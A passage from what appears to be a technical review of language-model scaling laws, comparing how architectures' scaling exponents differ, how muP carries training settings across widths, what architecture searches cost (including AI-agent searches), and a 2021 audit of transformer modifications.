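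*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2024 estimate that the training compute of notable models grows by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, compute budgets grow by a factor of 1.6 in about four months, so a laboratory that kept the old design could catch up by waiting that long and spending more. Growth may have changed since 2024, and if budgets only doubled each year, catching up would take about eight months.

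The multiplier also depends on how steep the curve is. With β = 0.366, as in the corrected fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' data, the same 10% is equivalent to a factor of only 1.3, or two and a half months. On a flatter curve, adding data lowers the loss more slowly, so other ways of lowering it matter more.

Somebody has to pay for even four months of budget growth. A multiplier of 1.6 cuts 38% off the cost of reaching a given loss, which would save $380 million on a $1 billion training run and $3.8 billion on a $10 billion run. A laboratory can also adopt the new design and scale it up. The argument is therefore a poor reason to reject an improvement that someone has already found. It is a better reason to put effort into scaling rather than searching for new designs, since a larger budget lowers the loss predictably and a search may find nothing.

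### Evidence that designs share an exponent

The first step of the argument, that a better design lowers only a coefficient, goes back to *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu. They measured how error falls with more training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For language modelling, they compared the LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard recurrent layer before the transformer, with the recurrent highway network, which updates its state quite differently. They trained both on between 0.1% and 40% of a billion-word collection and searched for the best model size for each amount of text.

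Both designs improved with an exponent of 0.0656, to within 1%. Four-layer LSTMs did about 1.5% worse than two-layer LSTMs, but their curve was just as steep. In speech recognition, a recurrent model and one that also used attention shared an exponent of 0.299. Across the four tasks, however, exponents ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35. Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better architecture shifts the error curve down without making it steeper.

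Even so, small shifts can be valuable on such a flat curve. At an exponent of 0.0656, a model needs about 25% more text to make up for a loss that is 1.5% higher.

Hestness and colleagues also came close to giving the practical advice in step 4. They wrote that advances in architecture "often depend on unreliable epiphany" and described larger datasets and more computation as a lower-risk complement to the search for better architectures. But they did not want to replace that search, and they expected very large gains in language modelling if anyone found a way to raise the exponent. They tested no transformers, so their result does not show that the transformer shares an exponent with other architectures.

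In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) offer a reason why the exponent might depend on the data and hardly at all on the model. A photograph of a face has thousands of pixels, but most of the variation between such photographs comes from a few things, such as the angle, lighting and expression. The number of these independent directions is the data's *intrinsic dimension*, d. In their theory, a model divides the space of possible inputs into small regions and makes a separate estimate in each. Halving the width of the regions requires 2^d times as many regions, and so 2^d times as many parameters or training examples. If the model fits a straight line within each region, its error shrinks with the square of the region's width, and the squared error shrinks with the fourth power. The exponent is then about 4/d. It would be 0.4 for data with 10 dimensions and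 0.1 for data with 40, whichever network learned from them.

Bahri and colleagues measured exponents very close to 4/d on artificial data whose dimension, d, they could set. The match was less clear on real images. Adding noise to the images changed the exponent a lot, while merging image categories did not, which fits the idea that the inputs determine it. But these networks were image classifiers, not language models. Although the theory makes the data the main influence on the exponent, it doesn't rule out an effect from architecture. In the image classifiers, the exponent rose with the network's width up to a point, and Bahri and colleagues suggest using it as a target for automated architecture search.

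Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and propose that today's language models have fixed exponents, which neither the details of the architecture nor those of the data change. Their formula is

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/width + c₃/depth + L₀

where τ is training time, weighted by the learning rate, and L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. Each of the other terms has its own mechanism:

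- **Training time.** As a model becomes confident in its predictions, softmax makes the gradients shrink, so each further step helps less. The loss then falls with the cube root of training time.
- **Width.** A model represents more features than its vectors have entries, so the features overlap and interfere with each other. The interference falls in proportion to 1/width.
- **Depth.** Most layers make similar small corrections, and their errors partly average out. What remains falls in proportion to 1/depth.

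If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows with the cube of the width, so both size terms fall as N^(−1/3). The data term has the same exponent, because the number of tokens grows with training time when every step uses new text. Splitting extra compute evenly between parameters and tokens makes each grow as the square root of compute, so the loss above L₀ falls as C^(−1/6). The corrected exponents for Hoffmann and colleagues' models, 0.348 and 0.366, are close to the predicted 1/3.

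This is suggestive, but Liu and Gore write that the hypothesis needs further verification. In their main fits, they fixed the exponents at the predicted values and adjusted only the coefficients, so a good match shows that an exponent of 1/3 is compatible with the data, but not that other values fit worse. When they let the time exponent vary for four models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37, which is stronger support. All three model families in the paper are dense transformers, so it doesn't test the prediction that mixtures of experts would have the same exponents. It doesn't test recurrent models either.

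Liu and Gore recommend almost the opposite of step 4. They argue that if designers can't change the exponents, researchers should study the coefficients, which still depend on architecture and data. Their compute exponent of 1/6 makes this reasonable. A design that lowered the compute coefficient by 10% would reduce the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 0.9^(−6), or about 1.9. Architecture can therefore still matter a good deal even if every design has the same exponent.

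### Evidence that exponents differ

Kaplan and colleagues varied the transformer's shape and also compared it with the LSTM. LSTMs did as well as transformers on tokens near the beginning of the context but worse on later ones, as expected given their fixed-size state. The transformer's advantage therefore depends on the length of the text, and a test on short passages would understate it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that two designs differ only by the same constant factor under all conditions, though it does not by itself show that their scaling exponents differ.

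Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google (2022) made a broader comparison in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. They trained more than 100 models of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same text for the same number of steps. The table gives the loss of six designs in nats and the slope of a straight line that they fitted to each design's loss against its computation. A higher slope means faster improvement.

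| Design | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 | 0.54 |
| Evolved Transformer (found by automated search) | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 | 0.44 |
| Mixture of softmaxes (a transformer with a richer output layer) | 2.37 | 1.98 | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.45 | 0.43 |
| Lightweight convolutions (each token reads only its neighbours) | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 | 0.32 |
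| Performer (linear attention) | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – | 0.25 |
| Switch Transformer (mixture of experts) | 2.01 | 1.85 | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 0.23 |

Some rankings change with size. The Evolved Transformer is slightly ahead of the standard one at the smallest size and clearly behind at the largest. Lightweight convolutions start almost level with the transformer, but tripling their size from Large to XL lowers the loss by only 0.01. A test at only the smallest size would have made these designs look about equally good.

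The slopes are less reliable than the rankings. The Switch Transformer has the lowest slope in the table largely because its biggest version did worse than the next largest, and Tay and colleagues warn that they had scaled the biggest version badly. Mixtures of experts like it have since become the usual choice for the largest open models. The mixture of softmaxes also has a lower slope than the standard transformer, although its loss is lower at all five sizes. A design that starts with a lower loss has less room to improve before it reaches the loss that no model can avoid, so its slope is lower. Scaling exponents correct for this by subtracting the unavoidable loss first, but these slopes do not. The poor results for Performer and for convolutions are harder to attribute to these problems.

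In this study, the standard transformer's loss fell more steeply with added computation than that of any other design. Tay and colleagues conclude that drastic changes to attention are risky in an expensive training run, and suggest that this may be why most large models have kept a fairly plain transformer design. On this reading, laboratories keep the transformer because architecture matters a lot and the alternatives they know of scale worse.

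Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents more directly. They trained three kinds of small model on the same web text: an LSTM, a transformer with older parts (normalisation after each layer, GELU and sine-wave positions), and a transformer with modern parts (RMSNorm before each layer, SwiGLU and rotary positions). They subtracted 1.9 nats of unavoidable loss and fitted how quickly the remaining loss fell with compute. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the older transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

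With exponents this far apart, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the compute budget. If an LSTM gets ten times as much compute, a modern transformer needs only 10^(0.067/0.093), or about 5.3, times as much as before to match its loss. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget therefore raises the compute multiplier, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's at equal loss, by a factor of about 1.9. In the experiments, the multiplier was 7.9 at a loss of 3.4 nats above the floor and 29 at 2.5 nats above it.

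The same calculation for the two transformers gives an increase of only about 10% for each tenfold rise in budget, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as no real difference. Changing the normalisation, activation and position encoding seems to have lowered the coefficient but barely changed the exponent, as the shared-exponent argument implies. Replacing the recurrent layer with attention changed the exponent more.

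At a typical 2023 budget of about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes an extrapolated factor of 352. Dividing compute between parameters and tokens as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, rather than as Kaplan and colleagues did, contributes another factor of 3.7. All the improvements that don't depend on scale together contribute a factor of only 2.6.

*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) reviews more recent cases in which a design suited to the structure of a task changed the exponent. In one case from physics, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2026) found that neural networks that predict the forces on a molecule's atoms scale with different exponents when their architecture guarantees that rotating the molecule rotates the predicted forces with it. Bahri and colleagues' theory may explain this. A network that doesn't have to learn the effect of rotation faces data with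 three fewer dimensions, and fewer dimensions mean a higher exponent. With 12 dimensions, for example, removing three would raise 4/d from 0.33 to 0.44.

In a case closer to language, Cagnetta and colleagues (2025) trained networks on artificial languages with a strict hierarchy, in which small groups of symbols form larger groups. Convolutional networks, which have a similar structure, improved faster than transformers. Real language is much less regular, and nobody has found a property of it that designers could build into a network as cleanly as rotation.

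The most relevant case for large language models is a mixture-of-experts model that runs its middle layers twice. A different Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this looped model with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, closely matching their computation per token, parameter counts and KV cache sizes. The looped model's loss fell faster as compute grew. But the two models also differed in width, number of experts and attention settings, so looping may not be the only cause.

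Wang also lists opposing results, including a translation study by Bansal and colleagues (2022) in which several changes left the data exponent stable. The proposed test to decide between the two views is to train two designs on two tasks and see whether the design with the better exponent differs between tasks.

### Which comparisons can measure an exponent?

Exponents are hard to measure because curves with quite different exponents can look nearly the same over a limited range. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) fitted curves to the error of an image model trained on up to 500 million examples. Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted almost equally well, with 0.24 the best, but the curve with 0.40 better predicted the error at one to two billion examples. The difference matters for planning because halving the avoidable error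 takes 18 times as much data with an exponent of 0.24 and less than 6 times as much with 0.40.

A good test therefore needs a wide range of model sizes, several runs at each size and, ideally, a check on larger models left out of the fit. Each design should also be tuned separately.

| Comparison | Designs | Range | Finding on exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | Two kinds of recurrent network | 400-fold in data | Equal to within 1% |
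| Tay and colleagues | Ten, mostly transformer variants | At most five main sizes per design | Slopes differ, but are not true exponents |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM, older and modern transformer | 1.6 to 29 million parameters | LSTM lower, transformers nearly equal |
| Liu and Gore | Dense transformers only | 70 million to 12 billion parameters in one of three families | Compatible with one third |
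| Beck and colleagues | Modern recurrent model and transformer | 80 million to 7 billion parameters | Stable within each design |

Gundlach and colleagues report statistical errors of at most 0.001 on their exponents, but these measure only how closely the points follow the fitted line. Their models are tiny by current standards. By the rule of six, the largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, so the estimate for 2023 extends the line by a factor of tens of thousands. They show that this extrapolation is fragile, since making the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents 25% smaller or larger changes their estimate of the total gain since the LSTM from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860.

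The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. During training, its error signal reached back only 32 tokens, while the transformer could attend to all 128 tokens of each passage. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they found little research on how to scale LSTMs and that better settings might narrow the gap. The multiplier's growth from 7.9 to 29 is more convincing than the figure of 352 because it occurs at or near the sizes they trained. That growth also agrees in direction with Kaplan and colleagues' results.

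*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports the test with the widest range of compute. The developers of xLSTM, a modern recurrent design descended from the LSTM, trained 672 models on the same data with the same recipe, and the largest run used about 30,000 times as much compute as the smallest. At every compute budget, xLSTM reached a lower loss than a transformer modelled on Meta's Llama 2. So recurrent layers in general do not necessarily scale as poorly as the LSTM.

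In that paper, Beck and colleagues varied the number of training tokens per parameter from 22 to 2,200 and found that each design's exponent stayed the same throughout. A small xLSTM model therefore keeps improving predictably when its developers train it on far more text than usual, as a transformer does. The finding doesn't show that the two designs have the same exponent.

There is also reason to expect xLSTM's advantage to shrink in larger models. For a given loss, the best xLSTM and the best transformer had about the same number of parameters, but xLSTM needed less compute because its recurrent layers require less computation than attention. That saving becomes a smaller share of the total as models get wider. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, with the 8,192-token context used in most of these runs, attention scores take 89% as much computation as everything else in a transformer of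 width 768, but 17% as much at a width of 4,096. If this saving in computation is the main source of xLSTM's advantage, the compute multiplier should fall as models grow, unless their contexts grow too.

The case for a shared exponent is therefore strongest among close variants of the transformer. The older LSTM probably has a different exponent, though the size of the difference is very uncertain. It is still unclear whether modern recurrent designs share the transformer's exponent.

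### Do small gains add up?

Even if each improvement reduces the compute needed by only a fixed factor, a laboratory can combine several. Ten changes that each reduce it by a factor of 1.2 would together reduce it by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. Compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, so it takes more than 15 months to grow that much. Dismissing each improvement because it is small therefore overlooks their combined effect.

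Real gains overlap, however. Two changes that fix the same weakness improve a model less than the product of their separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues measured the improvements between their LSTM and their modern transformer one by one and multiplied the results, they got 21.7. When they measured all the changes together, the gain was 7.9. If ten gains of 1.2 overlapped to the same degree, their combined gain would be about 3.4, equal to ten months of growth in compute, instead of 6.2.

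Finding the ten changes would also take time. If it took researchers five years, compute would grow about 1,200 times in that period at the same rate, so step 3 of the argument still holds. Better methods appear to have helped more over the long run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while compute grew roughly ten million times. But in Gundlach and colleagues' own reconstruction, which finds a 3,360-fold gain, most of the gain comes from the transformer's better exponent and a better balance of parameters and tokens, rather than from many small improvements.

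How fast architecture seems to progress also depends on the starting point. A modern mixture of experts gains about 63% in efficiency each year relative to an LSTM, because compute budgets keep growing and the transformer makes better use of them. Over a dense transformer, its advantage stays at about a factor of two as budgets grow, a rough figure that Gundlach and colleagues take from earlier research. For a laboratory whose next design has to beat today's transformer, that factor of two, equal to about six months of growth in compute, is the better guide to how much changing one part has improved efficiency.

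## How do simple scaling rules narrow the search for new designs?

Nobody can afford to train several frontier-sized models just to compare their designs. Developers instead choose a block in small models and enlarge it by a recipe that usually has four steps:

1. Repeat one block to make the whole stack.
2. Keep the block's proportions fixed, for example with a feed-forward layer four times as wide as the model, so that depth and width determine everything else.
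3. Use a scaling law to divide the compute budget between parameters and training tokens.
4. Tune the training settings on a small model and carry them over to the large one. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters.

The recipe saves a lot of money and lets a laboratory predict a result before paying for it. But each step works best for a stack of identical blocks whose behaviour in small models carries over to large ones. The transformer block has a long record of scaling this way, which a new design starts without.

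### Enlarging one block

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) contains a typical series of models. The smallest has 3 layers, a width of 96 and 5 million parameters, and the largest has 30 layers, a width of 1,504 and 902 million parameters. If the layers of a small model all differed, it would have no obvious 30-layer version. The designer would have to decide which layers to repeat and how much to widen each, and then test those decisions.

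The usual rule for step 3 comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, in which Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of several sizes at each budget to find the best size. Under their rule, ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as many tokens.

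Part of that disagreement came from the schedule for the learning rate, which developers lower gradually during training. Hoffmann and colleagues got the best results when the schedule ended at the same time as the training run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all their models, which made training on less text look worse than it was. This unsuitable schedule was one reason developers chose the wrong size for several very expensive models.

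As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the resulting rule of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss only for a fixed training budget, and many developers train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. The rule is also ambiguous for designs that differ from the dense block it was fitted to. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which is about 21 per parameter counting all parameters, or about 670 counting only the active ones. A developer with a new kind of layer needs another set of training runs to find the right ratio.

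### Carrying settings over with muP

The best learning rate for a small model is often wrong for a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) increased the width of a small image classifier from 256 to 8,192, and its best learning rate shifted about tenfold. The best rate for the narrowest model worked very badly in the widest. Transformers had the same problem.

The cause is visible in a tiny network whose output is (V · U)x, where x is a single number, U and V are vectors of n learned numbers, and n is the network's width. At the start, the entries of U have a variance of 1 and those of V a variance of 1/n, so V · U has a typical size of 1 at any width. A training step then adds θU to V, where θ is a number, and this changes the output by θ(U · U)x. Because U · U is a sum of n squares that average 1, it is about n. With the same θ, the step therefore changes the output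 about 32 times as much at a width of 8,192 as at 256.

The *maximal update parametrisation*, or muP, solves this by giving each kind of parameter its own scaling rule, so that all parts of the network change at a similar speed at any width. In the tiny network, it divides the learning rate of V by n, which cancels the factor of n in U · U. Lowering the learning rate for the whole network instead would leave the word embeddings almost untrained, because they move by about the same amount at every width.

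Suppose that a developer wants to train a transformer with a width of 4,096 and to tune it at a width of 256, which is 16 times smaller. With Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, the procedure is:

1. Set up both models by muP's rules. In the large model, the matrices inside the blocks and the output matrix get 1/16 of the small model's learning rate, while the embeddings keep the same rate. The output matrix also starts with smaller random numbers than usual. Attention divides its scores by d instead of √d, because queries and keys become correlated during training and their dot products then grow in proportion to d.
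2. Train many copies of the small model with different settings and pick the best.
3. Copy those settings to the large model and train it once.

Yang and colleagues used these two widths to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The small model had about 40 million parameters, and all the tuning took 7% as much compute as the final training run. The new model beat OpenAI's original of the same size on most tests and roughly matched the 13-billion-parameter version. But it also used a different position encoding and higher numerical precision, so muP may not account for all of the improvement.

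In principle, muP can be applied to new designs, because its theory covers neural networks in general and allows different layers to have different width ratios. But Yang and colleagues tested it only on transformers and one family of image networks. Carrying settings from shallow to deep transformers worked only with normalisation before each layer, so it would have failed for BERT, which normalises after each layer. Settings that prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, did not carry over reliably. The inventor of a new layer has to work out how its parameters should scale and then check the answer, which others have already done for the transformer.

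### Does the shape matter?

Using fixed proportions does no harm if all reasonable shapes perform equally well, but even a small difference in loss can take a lot of compute to make up. Kaplan and colleagues found a gap of up to 3% between a shallow, wide model and a deep, narrow one. In their formula, loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.050, so making up for a 3% higher loss takes 1.03^(1/0.050), or 1.8 times as much compute. That would add $80 million to the cost of a $100 million training run.

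Loss is also an incomplete measure of quality. In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) trained more than 200 versions of T5, Google's encoder-decoder transformer, whose base and large sizes follow BERT's. They confirmed that loss depends mainly on size and little on shape, but shape mattered much more after fine-tuning, which is further training on particular tasks. The table pairs three standard T5 models with deeper, narrower ones.

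| Model | Layers per stack | Parameters | Loss before fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12 | 223 million | 1.75 | 79.2 |
| Deeper Small | 24 | 193 million | 1.78 | 79.9 |
| XL | 24 | 2.9 billion | 1.49 | 84.4 |
| Deeper Large | 36 | 1.1 billion | 1.56 | 85.3 |
| XXL | 24 | 11.3 billion | 1.43 | 85.2 |
| Deeper XL | 32 | 3.8 billion | 1.50 | 85.4 |

In every pair, the deeper model has fewer parameters and a higher loss but scores better on language-understanding tests. A search that ranked these models by loss would have picked the lower-scoring model each time. Extra depth stopped helping at around 32 to 36 layers. It also makes a model harder to run in parallel, because layers must run one after another, while many chips can share the work of a wide layer. The tests used encoder-decoder models, so today's chatbots may not benefit from depth in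 the same way.

*The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) recommends the opposite. Fahim and Karim trained 30 transformers with up to 7 billion parameters and concluded that width should grow with compute to the power of 0.34 and depth only to the power of 0.12. With 100 times the compute, a model would become 4.8 times as wide but only 1.7 times as deep. At about 7 billion parameters, a model with 32 layers reached a loss of 2.30, while a narrower one with 64 layers did worse, at 2.42. They attribute this to the training signal, which weakens as it travels down the stack and leaves the lowest layers poorly trained.

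The comparison at 7 billion parameters is a good reason to avoid very deep, narrow models, but the general law is much less certain. Fahim and Karim trained each shape only once and used the same learning rate for all of them, although the best rate depends on width. Their approximate formula for the greatest useful depth gives 19 layers at a width of 2,432, yet their best 3-billion-parameter model has 40 layers at that width. The number of parameters is proportional to depth × width², so their growth rates also imply that it should rise as compute to the power of 0.80, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found a power of about 0.5. Developers already widen models somewhat faster than they deepen them, as the step from BERT-base to GPT-3 shows.

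Small runs can also point to the wrong proportions. In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) trained BERT-like models whose width was either 32 or 64 times their depth. The ratio of 32 looked better in the smallest models, but the performance curves crossed, and 64 looked at least as good in larger ones. The uncertainty ranges overlapped there, so the small runs could not show which ratio was better.

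*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) points out that no existing theory shows that the common fixed ratio of depth to width makes the best use of compute. In the paper's simplified model, the best way to increase depth along with width depends on the structure of the data. The usual ratio is therefore a convenient convention that is probably close to the best, though small improvements may be possible.

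### What a search costs

A laboratory that doubts the standard architecture can train models with alternative designs and compare them. By the rule of six (six operations per parameter per token), training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Training a thousand such models would take 1.2 × 10²³ operations, or 38% of the number used to train GPT-3.

Most researchers could not have run the thousand-candidate search in 2020, and at most universities they still can't, but a large laboratory now can. The same rule, applied to active parameters, gives an estimate of about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the search would take little more than 1% of that.

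Testing designs on smaller models greatly reduces the compute a search needs. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters trains on 100 times fewer tokens than one with 1 billion. It also has 100 times fewer parameters, so training it takes 10,000 times less compute. A thousand of these small runs together use a tenth of the compute of a single run at 1 billion parameters. But the best design at 10 million parameters may not be the best at 1 billion.

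Researchers can compromise by searching in stages. For example, they could train 1,000 candidates at 10 million parameters, the best 50 at 100 million, and the best 5 of those at 1 billion. This would take about 6.7 × 10²⁰ operations in total, or 0.2% of GPT-3's training run. However, the first stage would eliminate designs that do well only at larger sizes.

Real searches reduce computation in similar ways. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) describes an evolutionary search for small, fast hybrid models. The search repeatedly changes one feature of a promising model, such as the type of one layer or the number of blocks, and tests the result. Each test takes about two hours on 32 A100 graphics processors. The search scores each candidate by its loss after this short training run, assuming that early progress predicts the final result.

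### What automated searches have found

Most automated searches have rearranged layers that people had already invented. *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier searches over transformers for translation (the Evolved Transformer, 2019), more efficient left-to-right transformers (Primer, 2021), and mixtures of attention, convolution and recurrent layers (STAR, 2024, and Composer, 2025). All of them chose from ready-made modules or known families of operations.

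Other searches show more clearly what a given budget can find. Tuli, Dedhia and colleagues (2022), in *FlexiBERT*, searched for BERT-like models whose layers could differ from one another. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, built ASI-Arch, a system of AI agents that invents and tests recurrent layers. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, gave a similar task to a team of newer agents. Woehrle and colleagues ran a search that did not start from ready-made layers.

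| Search | What could vary | Size or budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuli and colleagues | Width, feed-forward layer and mixing operation of each of 2 or 4 layers | Up to 33 million parameters, about 300 GPU-days | Best mixed model scored 3% higher than the best uniform one |
| Xu and colleagues | The recurrent layer | 1,773 experiments | 105 designs beat DeltaNet, an earlier recurrent layer |
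| Liu and colleagues | The recurrent layer | 80 proposals at 150 million parameters, winner retrained at 1.3 billion | Winner beat Gated DeltaNet-2, the recurrent layer it started from |
| Woehrle and colleagues | Combinations of basic operations | Models of about 0.3 to 20 million parameters | Capable models, with no attempt at a record |

#### Layers that differ

Tuli and colleagues let each layer use attention, a convolution (which combines neighbouring tokens), or a fixed mathematical transform that mixes all tokens without learned weights. Even with at most four layers, this gave 3.32 billion designs. If each took as much compute to train as the 10-million-parameter example, training them all would take 127 times as much compute as training GPT-3. They instead trained a second network to predict a design's score, tested designs whose predicted scores were high or very uncertain, and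 reused the weights of similar models where they could.

Their best model has attention in the first two layers and a cosine transform in the last two, which are half as wide. It has only two kinds of layer, although all four could have been different. It scored 72.9 on the GLUE language tests, compared with 64.0 for a standard small BERT with slightly more parameters. But 2.5 points of that gap came from a larger training budget for the finished model, so the 3% advantage over uniform models in the same search is a better estimate of the benefit of varying the layers.

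There was no standard way to enlarge the result, so Tuli and colleagues drew rules from the best small models, such as using the cosine transform in deeper layers, and applied them by hand to build a 319-million-parameter version. It scored 89.1 on GLUE, slightly above the 88.5 scored by RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT. The design can't generate text without changes, because a cosine transform mixes in later tokens as well as earlier ones.

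#### Searches run by AI agents

The best design from ASI-Arch improved on DeltaNet by nearly three times the margin of Mamba2, another recurrent layer, though DeltaNet is easier to beat than a transformer. Only about 6% of the experiments succeeded. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which reports the same number of rounds and successful designs, adds that the system started with about 150 notes from 100 papers on linear attention and related designs. Five of the 105 successful designs went on to larger tests.

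Liu and colleagues used 16 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but with instructions from different fields, such as dynamical systems or streaming algorithms. In each round, one agent proposed a change to Gated DeltaNet-2, two reviewing agents checked the proposal, another agent wrote the code, and a training run tested the change. The original layer stores information about earlier tokens in a matrix, and the winning design adds a single vector as a second memory. At 1.3 billion parameters, it beat the original layer on language modelling, common-sense reasoning and retrieval.

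This search took little compute. By the rule of six, 80 training runs, each with 150 million parameters and 15 billion tokens, take at most 1.1 × 10²¹ operations, or about 0.3% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Retraining the winner once at 1.3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens, took about 70% as much compute as the whole search.

Agents can also get stuck on familiar ideas. When Liu and colleagues removed the instructions from different fields, progress stopped early. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), which is not specifically about language models, reports that a language model's proposals improved a design quickly before the gains levelled off. A conventional search over combinations of the design's parts then improved it further.

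#### Starting from basic operations

Woehrle and colleagues built their search from basic operations such as addition, matrix multiplication and softmax, without ready-made attention or recurrent layers. A grammar, or set of rules, determined which operations could fit together. A random combination can easily give the model access to the token it is supposed to predict, so the grammar tracks which numbers contain information from later tokens and masks them where necessary. They also checked for such leaks by replacing everything after a given point in a text with padding and confirming that the predictions up to that point stayed the same.

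The search found models that could compete with small transformers and with Mamba, so useful designs exist outside the usual modules. But the largest comparison models had only 20 million parameters, and nobody knows how the new designs would perform at a billion parameters. Woehrle and colleagues suggest that narrow search spaces explain why automated search did not discover attention before people did. For example, a search that only rearranges convolutions cannot produce a transformer.

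The eight other searches for new language-model designs in this section, including *Nemotron-Flash*, all stayed within known families of layers. Their failure to replace the transformer is therefore weak evidence that nothing better exists.

### Which designs do the rules filter out?

New designs that need different training settings from their baselines are at a disadvantage because, as Yang and colleagues note, many papers train both with the same settings. Reusing settings across model sizes can also distort a forecast. When Ivgi and colleagues fine-tuned small models for question answering with settings meant for BERT-base, the small models did worse than they could have, and error appeared to fall with model size with an exponent of 0.30. When they tuned each size separately, the exponent was 0.22.

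The search by Liu and colleagues used filters of this kind. Every candidate had the same optimiser settings, and the team rejected any design whose training steps took at least 1.2 times as long as the baseline's. Designs that needed more computation per token received fewer training tokens. These limits are sensible for a search on a small budget. But new designs often run slowly until an engineer writes efficient code for them, so a speed limit can reject a good design because its first implementation is slow.

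Designs that do better only at large scale are harder to keep in the search. Suppose a new design's avoidable loss is 5% higher than a transformer's in the 10-million-parameter test, but falls with compute at an exponent of 0.100 instead of 0.093. A search at 10 million parameters would probably reject the new design. Yet the two designs would have equal loss after compute had grown about a thousandfold, and at GPT-3's budget, the transformer would need 2.1 times as much compute to match the new design.

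It is unknown how many designs lose in small tests but would do better at larger sizes. The plain transformer itself would have narrowly lost to the Evolved Transformer if Google's 2022 comparison had stopped at the smallest size.

Simple scaling rules still allow some changes to the architecture. Mixtures of experts, compressed attention and recurrent layers have all entered large models since 2018. Each can replace one layer of the block without changing the width, the residual connections or the repeated stack, so developers can still scale up the model in the usual way. A design without a repeated block would lose most of the benefits of these rules, and its inventors would have to show much larger gains to justify the extra work.

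Researchers could more fairly judge designs that only do well at larger sizes by training each candidate at several sizes and ranking it by how fast it improves. This takes more compute, and the differences are small. In the example above, the ratio between the two designs' avoidable losses changes by only 1.6% for every tenfold increase in compute, and a poorly chosen learning rate at one of the sizes could easily hide that.

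## Do improvements found in small models hold in larger ones?

A laboratory that chooses its architecture by testing small models relies on the gains carrying over to large ones. A published improvement also has to work with other people's code and training settings. Two audits, in 2021 and 2026, retested many published changes to the transformer under equal conditions, and most didn't help. However, two ideas that did badly in the 2026 audit are used in some form in Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.

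### The 2021 audit

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) investigated why developers had adopted so few of the changes proposed since 2017. They rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in one codebase and compared them with a baseline encoder-decoder transformer with 223 million parameters. They trained each variant on about 34 billion tokens with almost the same settings, and usually kept either its parameter count or its computation close to the baseline's. They then fine-tuned the models for language understanding (the SuperGLUE tests), summarisation and question answering, and trained separate models for translation.

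| Variant | Parameters | Training steps per second | Final loss | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223 million | 3.50 | 1.838 | 71.7 |
| GELU | 223 million | 3.58 | 1.838 | 75.8 |
| SwiGLU | 223 million | 3.53 | 1.789 | 76.0 |
| RMSNorm | 223 million | 3.68 | 1.821 | 75.5 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 232 million | 2.24 | 1.821 | 76.8 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.1 billion | 3.18 | 1.758 | 75.4 |
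| Evolved Transformer | 217 million | 3.09 | 1.863 | 73.7 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 224 million | 4.07 | 1.989 | 63.1 |
| Universal Transformer (one block applied repeatedly) | 84 million | 0.88 | 2.053 | 70.1 |
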